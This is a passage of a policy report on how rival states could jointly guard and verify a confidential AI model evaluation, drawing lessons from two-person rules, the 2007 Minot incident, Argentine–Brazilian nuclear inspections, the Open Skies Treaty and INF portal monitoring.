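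A simple pair from rival states has a similar weakness, because B's guard already works for B, so B only needs to recruit A's guard. If each guard has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that A's guard is corrupt is one in 20, while the chance that both members of an ordinary pair are corrupt is one in 400. A can reduce its risk to one in 400 by posting two guards of its own, provided that B cannot recruit both through the same contact or threat. The 5% is only a planning assumption, but the argument for a second guard holds at any plausible rate. Cankaya suggests something similar for inspectors, who would come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

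Rivalry also makes it easier to screen guards. The U.S. Air Force lets foreign nationals join two-person teams at allied bases, but requires the host nation to run an equivalent screening programme. A does not need to screen B's guards for loyalty, because it already assumes that they serve B, though it still has to search them for tools and receivers.

Former rivals have sent inspectors to each other's countries, and treaty partners have put escorts on observation flights. But guarding a rack day and night gives each side much more time to try to compromise the other's guards.

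### Obstruction, distraction and recruitment

The duty to stop a wrong act is easy to abuse. If A expects a bad score, its guards can object to every cable check as suspicious. A script like PTI's would limit this. If both states have agreed on every step beforehand, a guard may object only when somebody departs from the script, and the recordings will show whether anyone did.

A script also makes it easier to find suitable guards. The U.S. Army sometimes allows a cleared person without full training to serve as the second member of a pair. That is tolerable when the first member is loyal, but a state that sent an untrained guard to watch its rival would have almost no protection. Yet each state would want the other's guards to know as little as possible about attacking computers. For a similar reason, the Department of Defense bars people with access to Sigma 14, a class of sensitive weapon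 data, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Because technicians would only swap whole servers, the guards would need to recognise only a short list of permitted actions and could treat everything else as wrong.

Rules against distraction are harder to write. The Air Force allows exceptions to its two-person rule in emergencies that threaten people or the weapon, but B might stage one. If one of B's guards collapses, a lone guard from A has to choose between helping him and watching the rack. With two guards, A can do both. If everyone has to leave the room, the machine should wipe its keys before the door opens.

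B's guards may also spend months beside the same people from A and learn about their debts, grievances and families. PTI repeats its background checks at least every five years, which seems not often enough for someone who meets a rival's agents every day. Random pairings and short postings would give B less time to recruit any one person.

Guards are probably more likely to collude to hide a lapse than to steal. If guards from both states fall asleep, for example, all of them have a reason to keep quiet about it. The Army treats any breach of two-person integrity as a reportable incident, but A and B would do better not to rely on the guards to report themselves. A sensor could raise an alarm whenever either state has fewer than two people awake and in the room.

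### Locks, seals and cameras for one rack

Each state would fit its own lock to the room and to the rack. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes that American missile silos place two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both, and the rack's locks could follow the same principle. The guards on duty should carry no keys. Separate key officers from both states would come only for scheduled openings, so bribing a guard would not be enough to open the rack.

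The Air Force does not let the people who control the door of a no-lone zone form a team with anyone inside. A and B could copy this by staffing the door separately. A door guard who was helping a thief would then still have to get past the guards in the room.

Each state would also put its own seal on every panel. In the Air Force, only two-person teams may fit seals, and other people keep the spares, so a thief can't break a seal and replace it with a spare. If a seal is broken, the Air Force keeps control of the system while it investigates, and reseals it only after checking that nothing is wrong. At the rack, a broken seal should also stop the test immediately, because A's weights may be leaking while the guards dispute who broke it.

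Each state would use its own cameras, with recorders that stay inside the room. At the end of each day, the two states could exchange hashes of their recordings, so that neither could later edit its own without the other noticing.

PTI's ceremonies include outside witnesses, who hold no key and need an escort at all times. A witness from a third country could do the same job at the rack. If A's guards say B's technician touched a cable and B's guards deny it, the witness's account and the camera footage would provide further evidence. B might bribe the witness to lie, but the witness could not give B access to the machine.

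### Who can act and who can block

A threshold scheme divides a secret key into *n* shares so that any *t* of them can rebuild it, while fewer reveal nothing. To split the secret 42 into three shares, any two of which are enough, a simple scheme picks a random line whose height at zero is 42. If the line rises by 7 at each step, the shares are its heights at one, two and three, which are 49, 56 and 63. Any two heights fix the line and so reveal the 42, but many lines pass through a single height. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret.

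If each of *n* parties has one share and any *t* of them can act together, then any *n* − *t* + 1 can block the others by refusing. Raising *t* therefore makes it harder for a coalition to act but easier for one to block.

| Scheme | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both needed | Only both together | Either one |
| A, B and a witness, all needed | Only all three | Any one |
| A, B and a witness, any two needed | Any two, including B and the witness against A | Any two |
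| Using the root-zone key, 3 of 7 | Any three officers | Any five |
| Rebuilding the root zone's backup key, 5 of 7 | Any five shareholders | Any three |

PTI has good reason to tolerate missing people, since much of the internet depends on its signatures. It has recovery procedures for lost shares and signs about three months' worth of records at each regular ceremony. PTI's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* has staff make and store extra signatures if PTI fears that future ceremonies will be impossible. A failed test between A and B does much less harm, because both can reload their files if one state loses its half of the key. They can therefore require both states to agree before anyone opens the rack or starts the machine, and give the witness no share.

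Either state should be able to halt a run alone, but restarting it should require both. If they don't agree to restart within, say, 48 hours, the machine should wipe itself and the test should count as unfinished. A state that expects a bad score will be tempted to halt the run, so the agreement should allow each state perhaps one unexplained halt and treat a second as a refusal to be tested.

The timing of a halt can also carry a message. A week has 10,080 minutes, so choosing the minute of the halt could send about 13 bits to people outside. The machine has to stop at once, but the site could wait until the end of the day to announce the halt, which cuts the message to about three bits.

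### How many guards it takes

A place that somebody has to fill round the clock needs 168 hours of cover a week. A guard on a normal working week might spend about 36 hours at the post after breaks and handovers. Each state therefore needs

168 / 36 ≈ 4.7

or five people for every guard it keeps on duty. The last column of the table assumes that each guard is also away for eight weeks a year on leave, sick or in training.

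| Each state's guards on duty | People per state | With leave and training |
|---|---|---|
| One in the room | 5 | 6 |
| Two in the room | 10 | 11 |
| Two in the room and one at the door | 14 | 17 |
| Two in the room and two at the door | 19 | 22 |

The largest arrangement needs 44 people in total from the two states. At $200,000 per person, they would cost $8.8 million a year. For a single week-long test, three guards working eight-hour shifts could cover each post. But if the guards went home afterwards, somebody could tamper with the hardware before the next test. Replacing the hardware for each test would mean buying two new sets of three racks, one to use and one to dismantle, for about $24 million. Permanent guards are therefore cheaper for states that plan to test every year.

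### The missiles at Minot

In August 2007, a bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody on board knew about. Four groups should have checked what the missiles carried before take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, an official account, lists what went wrong. Crews in the storage area did not inspect every pylon, and the crew that towed them to the aircraft did not inspect the missiles. The control centre did not look the pylons up in its database. The bomber's navigator checked only the right wing, where the missiles were correctly disarmed. Munitions handlers at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the mistake.

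If four independent checks each missed 5% of errors, all four would miss about one error in 160,000. The checks at Minot were not independent, because the people doing them had picked up the same bad habits. The squadron had a signed weekly schedule but routinely worked from informal slides, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* describes. Someone swapped one pylon for another and recorded the change only on the slides. The base had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. Every change of plan at the rack, however small it seems, should go into the script that both states have signed.

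A second person adds little if neither person can see or understand what they are checking, and some of the people involved could not have done their checks properly. Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA* reports testimony that nobody was carrying a flashlight, which they needed to see the payload through a small window. The person who should have checked the tracking program had not been trained to use it.

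The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, examined the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. The *Phase I Report* of another official inquiry, the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, cites investigations that found a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. The report also considers a 2006 case in which the Air Force mistakenly sent ballistic missile parts to Taiwan. The two states would therefore need to jointly count their spare servers as well as guard the one in use.

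These findings concern routine and competence more than fatigue, but fatigue is an obvious risk for a guard watching a closed rack for eight hours. Guards could alternate between working in the room and monitoring the camera screens.

Guards from rival states may be less prone to the failure at Minot, where each group could assume that a colleague had already checked, because state A's guards have little reason to assume that state B's have done so. Their suspicion could still fade after an uneventful year, so the states should run surprise drills with dummy devices. The Air Force requires training seals that nobody could mistake for real ones. Once a drill is over, the dummies need to be just as distinguishable from real devices, or guards might one day mistake a real device for a forgotten dummy.

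## What the Argentine–Brazilian nuclear inspectorate shows

Argentine and Brazilian engineers have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992, although each country once feared that the other might build a bomb. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends the inspectors, and its rules are a working example for A and B of how rivals can staff an inspectorate. In 2004 Brazil also had a dispute with international inspectors because it wanted them to check machines without seeing them. A has a similar problem with its model.

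### From secret plants to shared inspectors

In November 1983 Argentina's military government announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235 and a bomb needs around 90%, but the same technology can produce both. Brazil's navy was secretly developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. No foreign inspectors checked either project, and neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

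Relations were already improving. The two governments settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when the military still ruled both countries. The civilian presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985, and in 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney round Pilcaniyeu. Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's centrifuges before announcing them publicly that September, and in 1988 took him to Aramar, the navy's nuclear centre in São Paulo state.

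The presidents' visits couldn't show whether any uranium was missing, but they opened up plants that each country had kept secret, which gave later inspectors a starting point. In November 1990 the presidents' successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, approved a common system of accounting for nuclear material. The agreement that created ABACC followed on 18 July 1991 and took effect within five months, after both congresses had approved it. ABACC's secretary, Marzo (2025), takes this as a sign of strong political support.

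That December the two countries and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The agreement took effect in March 1994 and gave the IAEA its own right to verify the nuclear material in both countries. Until then, the two countries had opened Pilcaniyeu and Aramar only to each other's inspectors.

### Counting the uranium

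The accounting system works much like a stocktake. For each plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with what they can measure:

*M* = *I*₀ + *R* − *S* − *I*₁

Here *I*₀ is the opening stock, *R* what the plant received, *S* what it shipped out, *I*₁ the closing stock and *M* the amount nobody can account for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,800 kg. It should have 10,200 kg left. If inspectors find 10,195 kg, *M* is 5 kg. That is cause for alarm if the measurements could be wrong by only 1 kg, but not if they could be wrong by 10 kg.

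Small errors matter because the total is so large. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, in some cases only after much further processing. ABACC counted 4,780 significant quantities in the two countries in 2025, so one is about 0.02% of the total. Inspectors cannot remeasure everything on each visit, so they seal containers and leave cameras behind, and then only have to recheck what somebody may have touched.

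### Who inspects whom

Neither country has a majority on ABACC's governing commission or in its secretariat. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country nominates two of the commission's four members, and the secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians. The secretariat's top Argentine and Brazilian officials swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. Inspectors never inspect their own country. Before a visit they collect their instruments and metal seals from ABACC, and the plant's operator accompanies them throughout.

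ABACC's inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Its list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines in 2024, and it used 55 of them that year. ABACC says that their jobs make them more effective, which is plausible, since people who run nuclear plants know where to look. However, an inspector who sees something valuable in the other country may take the knowledge back to a competing programme. Harack and colleagues suggest a job ban for human assessors to prevent this. ABACC's arrangement is tolerable when inspectors mostly see cylinders and ledgers, but it would be reckless to let an engineer from B's leading laboratory see A's weights and then return to that laboratory.

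In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, covered 75 facilities and carried out 119 inspections. According to its 2024 report, Argentina had 50 of the 75 facilities but took up only 156 days of inspectors' time, compared with 387 in Brazil. Part of the reason was a transfer of spent fuel at Brazil's Angra 2 power station, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Brazil also received 15 of that year's 17 unannounced inspections. A and B should likewise expect unequal burdens even with equal numbers of posts, especially if only one of them has a leading model.

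ABACC and the IAEA inspect together and share instruments. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. At four nuclear power plants, the equipment also sends reports to headquarters on whether it is working, so that staff can repair a fault before they lose track of the material. A sealed evaluation site might send a more restricted version of this signal to confirm that every sensor reads normal. Sharing a camera is fairly easy for these two agencies because both want to know whether uranium has gone missing, whereas A and B would each suspect the other of having rigged it.

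### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 a Brazilian state company was preparing to enrich uranium for power stations at Resende. When IAEA inspectors visited the plant, they found the centrifuges hidden behind panels. Brazil said that its navy had developed a centrifuge with valuable commercial secrets, and offered to let the inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out. Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding designs or parts it had obtained abroad. Others worried that Iran would demand the same treatment.

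The two sides reached an agreement that November, after inspectors had visited the plant again. Brazil reduced the size of the panels, and the inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but the centrifuges themselves stayed hidden. The plant opened in 2006.

The compromise works because inspectors can learn a good deal about an enrichment plant from outside the machines. Uranium that goes in has to come out again, either as product or as waste, and so does the uranium-235 it contains. If *F* is the mass of uranium fed in and *f*, *p* and *w* are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the mass of the product is

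*P* = *F* × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*)

Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and declares a product at 4% and waste at 0.3%. It should make about 111 kg of product. If inspectors confirm the percentages but find only 100 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 11 kg. The inspectors can find this shortfall without knowing how the centrifuges work.

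But an operator could bring in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe, enrich it and take it out the same way, and the declared figures would still balance. Reconnecting the pipes between the centrifuges could also help the plant produce bomb-grade uranium. The pipes therefore mattered much more to the IAEA than the inside of a centrifuge, and Brazil could show the pipes without revealing its most valuable secrets.

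| | Resende | A confidential evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner hides | The design of the centrifuges | A's weights |
| What goes in | Uranium that inspectors weigh and sample | B's questions |
| What comes out | Uranium that inspectors weigh and sample | The agreed score |
| What inspectors examine around it | Pipes and valves | Cables, fibres and pipes |
| How they check the result | The masses must balance | Other computers repeat the calculation |
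| What the inspecting side hides | Little except the dates of surprise visits | The questions |

The Argentine–Brazilian arrangement most resembles Cankaya's sealed room, because the machines stayed in Brazil and the inspectors came to them. The two differ in the last row, because Brazil had a secret to protect but the inspectors brought almost none of their own, whereas B's questions are as confidential as A's model.

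Model weights also differ from uranium because they can be copied. A stocktake can reveal that 25 kg of uranium is missing from a plant, but not that someone has copied A's weights, since A still has all of them. The covers were also much easier to trust than a processor's encryption. Brazil could see at a glance whether a panel was in place, but A cannot see whether someone has extracted a key from a chip.

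Resende also shows the risk of leaving such questions until late. Brazil had already installed the machines and the panels when the dispute became public, and the dispute took months to settle. A and B would do better to agree on what each may look at, and from where, before anyone orders the racks.

Inspecting the plant has since become routine. In December 2025 six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors took a course on Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. ABACC ran it with the Brazilian navy's technology centre and the company that operates the plant. B's guards may need similar lessons from A's engineers to recognise a normal repair, though A would want to decide what the lessons cover.

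### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's navy is building a nuclear-powered submarine, and Brazil now wants inspectors to verify the fuel for its secret reactor. *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026) lists Brazil and Australia as the first states without nuclear weapons set to acquire such vessels. Inspectors can't visit a submarine on patrol, and a close look at its fuel could reveal how the reactor performs.

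Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows a state to use nuclear material to power a submarine under special procedures, provided that it does not use the material for weapons. Brazil proposed its procedures in May 2022, and the IAEA responded that November with its own proposal, designed to protect Brazil's secrets while showing that no fuel had gone missing.

The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. The main practical advance was a way to compare the building of a land-based prototype reactor with its declared design without exposing sensitive details. The IAEA, ABACC and Brazil developed the method together and tried it at the prototype in September 2024. A neutral evaluation site would need a very similar method during construction.

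The procedures for the fuel have taken longer. The committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement met in Buenos Aires in October 2025 and in Rio de Janeiro in November 2026. In May 2026, Brazil (2026) told the NPT's review conference that it was still consulting both agencies on the procedures. Once they are ready, they go to the IAEA's governing board.

Four years of talks is discouraging, given that these parties have worked together since the 1990s and Brazil is hiding only one kind of reactor. The slow pace may partly reflect a lack of urgency, since the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*), although the prototype will need fuel sooner. A and B could not take this long over each new model, because it would be obsolete before the test began. They would have to negotiate one procedure and use it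 for every model.

### A model for others or a lucky exception

Marzo (2021) describes ABACC as a unique model system for peaceful nuclear energy and non-proliferation. Brazil told the review conference that ABACC had shown how regional ownership, mutual confidence and rigorous verification could strengthen security. In September 2026 ABACC took part in UN talks on a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, where organisers wanted to draw on its experience. Neither Marzo nor Brazil is a neutral judge, but the system has lasted through several changes of government in both countries and completed all its planned inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic.

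Politicians' statements still give the two countries a reason to keep the inspectors. In 2025 Brazil's energy minister did not rule out nuclear weapons as part of a future defence strategy, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. His ministry later said its nuclear work remained civilian. Argentina did not have to rely on that assurance, because its own inspectors were visiting Brazil's enrichment plants.

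Sceptics doubt that such an arrangement could work between real enemies. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that Argentina never wanted the bomb. The order of events also supports the sceptics, since the dam settlement, the cooperation agreement and the presidential visits all came before the first inspection. ABACC is therefore good evidence that inspectors can preserve trust between neighbours whose relations are already improving, but much weaker evidence that they can create trust between the United States and China.

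Brazil's public quarrel over Resende was with the IAEA, not Argentina, which supports the same conclusion. If Argentina had still thought that Brazil might be building a bomb across the border, it would have had the strongest reason to demand a look behind the panels.

The IAEA's presence makes ABACC's record hard to judge. ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the agreement, and the IAEA has consistently concluded that nobody diverted declared material. But a state that cheated would have had to fool both agencies, so nobody knows whether the neighbours' inspectors would have been enough by themselves. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. ABACC and the IAEA also work mainly from what the countries declare. The IAEA's additional protocol gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but Brazil insists that accepting one is voluntary. Testing a state's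 declared model would similarly miss any models the state did not declare.

ABACC's inspectors also count material and then leave. All the inspections in both countries in 2024 took 543 inspector-days. Two guards from each state watching one rack around the clock would work 12 eight-hour shifts a day and reach that total in about six weeks. A missed visit at a uranium plant is usually recoverable, because the seals and cameras are still there and the material is probably still in the building, but if the guards leave A's weights unwatched for an hour, the model may be stolen in that time.

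Some of ABACC's rules would be easy to copy, including an equal split of posts, alternating leadership and inspectors who work only in the other country, but the motive would be harder to reproduce. Argentina and Brazil both regarded the NPT as unfair because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and both were under foreign pressure over their enrichment plants. Inspecting each other let them answer that pressure several years before they joined the treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The United States and China have no stronger outside power to satisfy, so they would need their own reasons to want the test results.

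## What joint sensor checks and escorts under the Open Skies Treaty show

The Open Skies Treaty is a closer match for a test between the United States and China than the inspections between Argentina and Brazil. Russia and the NATO countries ran the treaty while their relations were getting worse, whereas Argentina and Brazil were already on better terms when their inspections began. Each member of the treaty let the others fly over its territory in unarmed aircraft and photograph its military bases. In return, the country being photographed could examine the cameras and put its own people on board.

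### A camera that sees only what rivals have agreed

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies to the Soviet Union in 1955, without success, and President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, but it did not take effect until January 2002, partly because the Russian military feared espionage (Spitzer, 2019, *Cooperative transparency*). Governments made more than 400 trial flights in the meantime, and the treaty eventually had 34 members.

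The treaty had to deal with the conflict between certification and authentication. The country being flown over needed to know that the aircraft's sensors would record no more than the rules allowed (certification), and the visitors needed proof that their pictures were genuine (authentication).

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) permits four kinds of sensor. Film and video cameras may show details no finer than 30 centimetres, heat sensors 50 centimetres and radar three metres. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can spot a tank but not its antenna. All members must be able to buy every sensor used, and the aircraft may not carry equipment for recording other countries' radio signals.

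### How members certify a camera

The annexes, which are in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a copy on a Latvian legal website, set out the original procedure:

1. The owner announces the examination at least 60 days ahead. At least two weeks ahead, it sends the participating countries photographs of each sensor and a description of every part.
2. Experts from other members, normally no more than 40, examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. The owner opens panels where necessary, and the visitors may take measurements and keep their notes private.
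3. The aircraft flies over a calibration target, a pattern of black and white bars of different widths. The experts may visit the target to check its dimensions.
4. Everyone studies the pictures together. The narrowest bar they can make out gives the resolution.
5. They write a report that sets the lowest height at which each camera may operate.
6. If the participating countries cannot agree on the report, nobody may use the aircraft for treaty flights.

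The height limit works because a camera sees less detail from further away. For a digital camera, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

*g* = *p* × *h* / *f*

where *p* is the width of the pixel on the sensor, *h* the height of the aircraft and *f* the focal length of the lens. Germany bought cameras with pixels 4.6 micrometres wide and lenses of up to 90 millimetres. With the longest lens, one pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground at about 5,870 metres, the height Germany planned for its high-altitude cameras.

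The host can enforce this altitude limit without trusting the camera's manufacturer, because its own people on board can read the altimeter. The nearest equivalent for protecting A's weights is an output cable too slow to carry them, but this would not protect B's questions, which are in a much smaller file.

A and B could copy the calibration flight. Before each evaluation, they could run a published model on published questions in the room, and each state could compare the answers with those it got at home. This would reveal a faulty machine or the wrong program, but not a trojan that activates only on a secret trigger.

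Two other rules are too weak for processors. The experts may not damage the aircraft or alter its wiring, and the owner has to submit only one aircraft from each group of the same type with the same sensors. These rules are reasonable for a camera, because its pictures show how much detail it captures. But a processor can give correct answers while leaking a key, so A and B would still need to take sample racks apart.

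### One flight from arrival to shared pictures

The visitors announce their arrival at least 72 hours ahead. When they land, the host checks the covers over the camera windows. Nobody can remove these covers from inside the aircraft, so if they are in place, the cameras filmed nothing on the way in.

Up to ten of the host's inspectors have eight hours to compare the visitors' aircraft with the certified version. They may use X-rays, ultrasound and video probes to look for hidden equipment. A 1992 decision also allowed a volt-ohm meter, according to a Federation of American Scientists summary. The visitors escort the inspectors and count their tools before and after the inspection, so that nobody leaves a device behind. Mixed teams could do the same when making repairs at an evaluation site.

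The host may also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target. If the sensors don't satisfy the host, it can propose a greater minimum height for the observation flight or refuse that flight.

The visitors choose a route, which may cover any point in the country, and submit it at least 24 hours before take-off. This gives the host time to hide sensitive equipment (BITS, 2018). A test announced in advance would similarly give A time to prepare a weaker model.

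During the flight, the host normally has two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. They may move around the aircraft, including the flight deck, but may not interfere with the crew. Nobody may transmit the pictures to the ground.

After landing, the two countries seal the film in each other's presence, and the country that develops it must let officials from the other watch. If there are two original negatives, the country that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep. The aircraft's supplier therefore could not doctor one negative and be sure of keeping the good one, much as a supplier of evaluation racks cannot know which set A and B will draw. Other members can buy copies (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

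The host may insist on supplying the aircraft, which largely removes the risk of hidden foreign equipment. The visitors then inspect the sensors and direct their use, and may operate the sensors if they give notice. By the end of the treaty's initial phase, the host had to provide sensors of every permitted type at the highest permitted capability, unless the two countries agreed otherwise.

A similar rule would work less well for evaluation hardware. A country that doubts an aerial photograph can often check it against satellite images, but B could check the score from A's machine only by repeating the calculation on its own computers.

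### The change from film to digital cameras

Manufacturers were giving up film, so in 2006 the members began working on rules for digital cameras. This was difficult because software can bring out extra detail in a digital picture after the flight, whereas the resolution of a developed negative is fixed. A digital camera could pass the test at a given height and still give its owner a sharper picture later.

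Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, describes more than seven years of experiments. One Polish experiment tested whether a picture was sharper where software had joined several smaller images. Almost 110 people took over 2,000 measurements and found no difference. The treaty's members rejected cameras with a mode that could almost double their resolution, because they found no verifiable physical way to disable that mode. They later banned all optical cameras that scan the ground line by line, because they need complicated processing that is hard to check.

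A and B should follow the same rule. If a server has a built-in radio, they should remove the radio or choose another server, even if the manufacturer promises that a software setting turns it off.

When members used film, they kept the negative as the original record. With digital cameras, software converts the raw data into a common file format while experts from both countries watch the conversion and copying. The experts then check that nothing else remains on the machines. This is a useful precedent for an evaluation room, where only the agreed score should be kept.

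The Open Skies Treaty offers a precedent for deleting data, but its method of sharing data would not work for these tests. Treaty members keep identical pictures and can study them again if a dispute arises years later, whereas states A and B cannot keep copies of each other's weights and questions. If A disputes the score after those files have been deleted, the two states will have little to examine except the logs, and would probably have to repeat the test with files that match the original hashes.

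| Open Skies practice | What A and B could do |
|---|---|
| Members limit the types of sensor and their resolution | Limit the parts, the program and the length of the result |
| Every member may join the examination | Examine the hardware together, and invite outside experts |
| The host inspects again before each flight | Compare the racks with the approved set before each test |
| The host's monitors fly on the aircraft | Keep guards from both states beside the racks |
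| Both countries keep the pictures | Share only the score and agreed logs |

The treaty allowed digital cameras without a new round of ratification. According to Security and Human Rights Monitor's *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023), the members took four years to overcome all reservations, most of them Russian, and approved the change in 2010.

Russia was the first to present a digital camera for examination, in September 2013. The 58 experts from 22 countries completed the examination despite technical problems. The United States withheld its signature for eight months. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that suspected the camera could gather more than its resolution suggested. The camera's first flight was over Poland in July 2014.

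### The dispute over the Tu-214ON

In 2018 Russia fitted a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON, with the same camera that the treaty's members had already approved for two older types. Inspectors went on four demonstration flights in May, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). TASS, citing the Russian defence ministry's newspaper, reported that 72 experts from 23 countries attended the final examination in September.

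On 11 September the United States alone refused to sign, without giving a reason. A week later, a senior American official told the Senate that Washington had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States signed on 24 September. A State Department official said the review had confirmed that the aircraft and camera met every requirement (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

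The inspection had worked, since the United States eventually accepted its result. But one government could block the result without explaining why. The treaty sets no deadline for explaining a refusal to certify, though a host that prohibits a flight must give the other members a written explanation within seven days.

A and B would therefore need both a time limit on objections and a rule that the objecting state must name a specific fault, so that the two states could repeat the relevant measurement together. A 13-day delay would be a nuisance, but an eight-month delay could make a test of a new model almost pointless.

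The other signatures probably pressured Washington to change its mind. Two states on their own would face no such pressure, which is another reason to invite outside witnesses to the hardware checks.

### Disputes over where aircraft could fly

Most disputes under the treaty were over access. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) defends the limit by saying that some visitors had flown about 1,600 kilometres back and forth over the region, disrupting the region's only international airport. Russia argued that one 500-kilometre flight could photograph up to 98% of the territory. Spitzer thinks full coverage would need rare weather, but that such a flight could photograph most known military sites if the clouds allowed.

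Another dispute came from the 2008 war in Georgia. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent, then applied to them a rule that keeps aircraft ten kilometres from the border of a non-member. Almost all other countries considered both regions part of Georgia, which was a member.

| Date | Dispute | Outcome | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | Could digital cameras beat the resolution limit? | New rules, then an eight-month American delay | Technical at first, then political |
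| From 2010 | Russia closed the strip beside Abkhazia and South Ossetia | Russia reopened it in 2018 but refused a flight there in 2019 | Political |
| From 2012 | Georgia refused Russian flights | Disagreement over quotas stopped regular flights in 2018 | Political |
| From 2014 | Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad | The United States restricted flights over Hawaii; Russia allowed one 505-kilometre flight in 2020 | Political |
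| September 2018 | The United States refused to certify the Tu-214ON | It signed 13 days later | Political use of a technical veto |
| September 2019 | Russia stopped part of an American–Canadian flight near a military exercise | Russia cited air safety and offered new dates, which the visitors declined | Disputed |

*U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (Reif, 2019) reports that the only treaty flight of 2018 was a special one over Ukraine in December. The cameras and inspectors were ready all year, but the members could not agree on who might fly over Georgia. A and B might have a similar dispute over which models they have to submit, and they would need to settle it before anyone spent months certifying a rack.

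None of these disputes arose because inspectors had caught a camera exceeding its limit, which is encouraging given that Russia alone hosted more than 500 flights. But successful cheating would have gone undetected, and there was fairly little to gain from it because the best commercial satellites already took pictures of similar resolution and the leading powers also had military satellites. The weights of a leading AI model would be worth far more to a thief, so A and B would face stronger attacks than the Open Skies inspectors probably ever did.

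### The American and Russian withdrawals

On 21 May 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty because of alleged Russian violations, according to the encyclopaedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*. The withdrawal took effect that November, after the required six months' notice. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin to leave too, but offered to reconsider if the United States signalled that it would return, according to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021). Isachenkov (2021) reported in *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* that President Putin signed the withdrawal law in June.

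The violations Washington had listed were mainly about access, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also accused Russia of photographing American infrastructure to help aim precision weapons. Russia replied that the treaty opened every member's whole territory to observation flights and that American aircraft photographed Russian infrastructure too.

Inspecting the cameras could not have settled that complaint, because a picture could obey every rule and still help someone choose a target. A could regret an honest test score for the same reason. If the score showed that A's best model was poor at finding flaws in software, B would learn something about A's military strength without stealing anything. A therefore has to decide which results it is willing to reveal before it agrees to the questions.

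## What resident inspectors and jointly trusted instruments show

Open Skies teams went home after a few days, but the guards at an evaluation site would have to stay. The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants for 13 years. They monitored what left the plants but did not go inside. Other nuclear projects tried to build an instrument that measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed fact about it, which is close to what A and B want from an evaluation rack.

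### Thirty inspectors at the gate

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had made one of them, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American account, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so the Americans had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

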